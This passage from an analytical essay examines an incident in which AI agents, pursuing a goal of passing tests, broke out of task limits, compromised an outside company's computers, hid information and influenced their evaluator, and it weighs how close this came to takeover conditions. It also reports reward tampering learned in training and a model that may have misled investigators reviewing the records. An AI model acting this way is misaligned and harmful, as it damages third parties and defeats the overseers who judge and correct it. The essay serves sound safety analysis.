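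This is some of the best evidence that an AI doesn't need one lasting goal to seek access and resources consistently, because each instance can work out for itself that they would help. Training may have made this easier. OpenAI found cases where agents had received reward after breaking out of a task's limits, and such attempts became more common over part of the research model's training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a similar effect on a small scale. Language models trained in four games with hidden loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering, often learned to exploit them without being told to. The agents at OpenAI may therefore have been following a learned habit instead of working out the strategy from scratch. In either case, a way of acting carried over between contexts, while the outcome it served was different each time.

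The behaviour also depended on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that using the tools and system prompt of ordinary ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that operators can control much of the behaviour through the context, but a company that runs millions of instances could still see many failures at a hundredth of the rate.

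### How close this came to the conditions for takeover

The incident shows that AI agents can seriously harm an outside company while pursuing a bounded goal that came from a prompt and would expire within days. Only one property was clearly present, a concern with the world outside the task. The agents cared about a scoring program's result and believed that controlling other people's computers would help them change it.

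A takeover would have done little to help an agent pass its test, because the agent had only until the end of its run to gain power and use it. Once it had passed, its task gave it no reason to keep anything it had gained. The altruistic agents complicate this, since an agent that wants later agents to pass has a reason to leave them more access than it had. A goal handed from each agent to the next could outlast all of them. But as far as anyone has reported, the agents' concern for one another was limited to passing the same kind of test.

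METR's investigation did not cover several questions that matter for takeover, including whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, how their behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of the records. It found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The lack of evidence for a hidden long-term goal is therefore a weaker reason to think there was none than it would be if people had read all the records.

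Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get, in a post giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. The two views are compatible, because if trying hard to pass a test is enough to produce an attack like this one, a more capable agent with a year-long task could do far more damage for the same reason.

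The incident provides almost no evidence about whether the agents also wanted something more lasting. Researchers would need to see what the agents did with their access after they had passed, but agents stopped running when they submitted their answers, and hundreds of others stopped abruptly on July 12th, before they had found the general method of cheating they were looking for.
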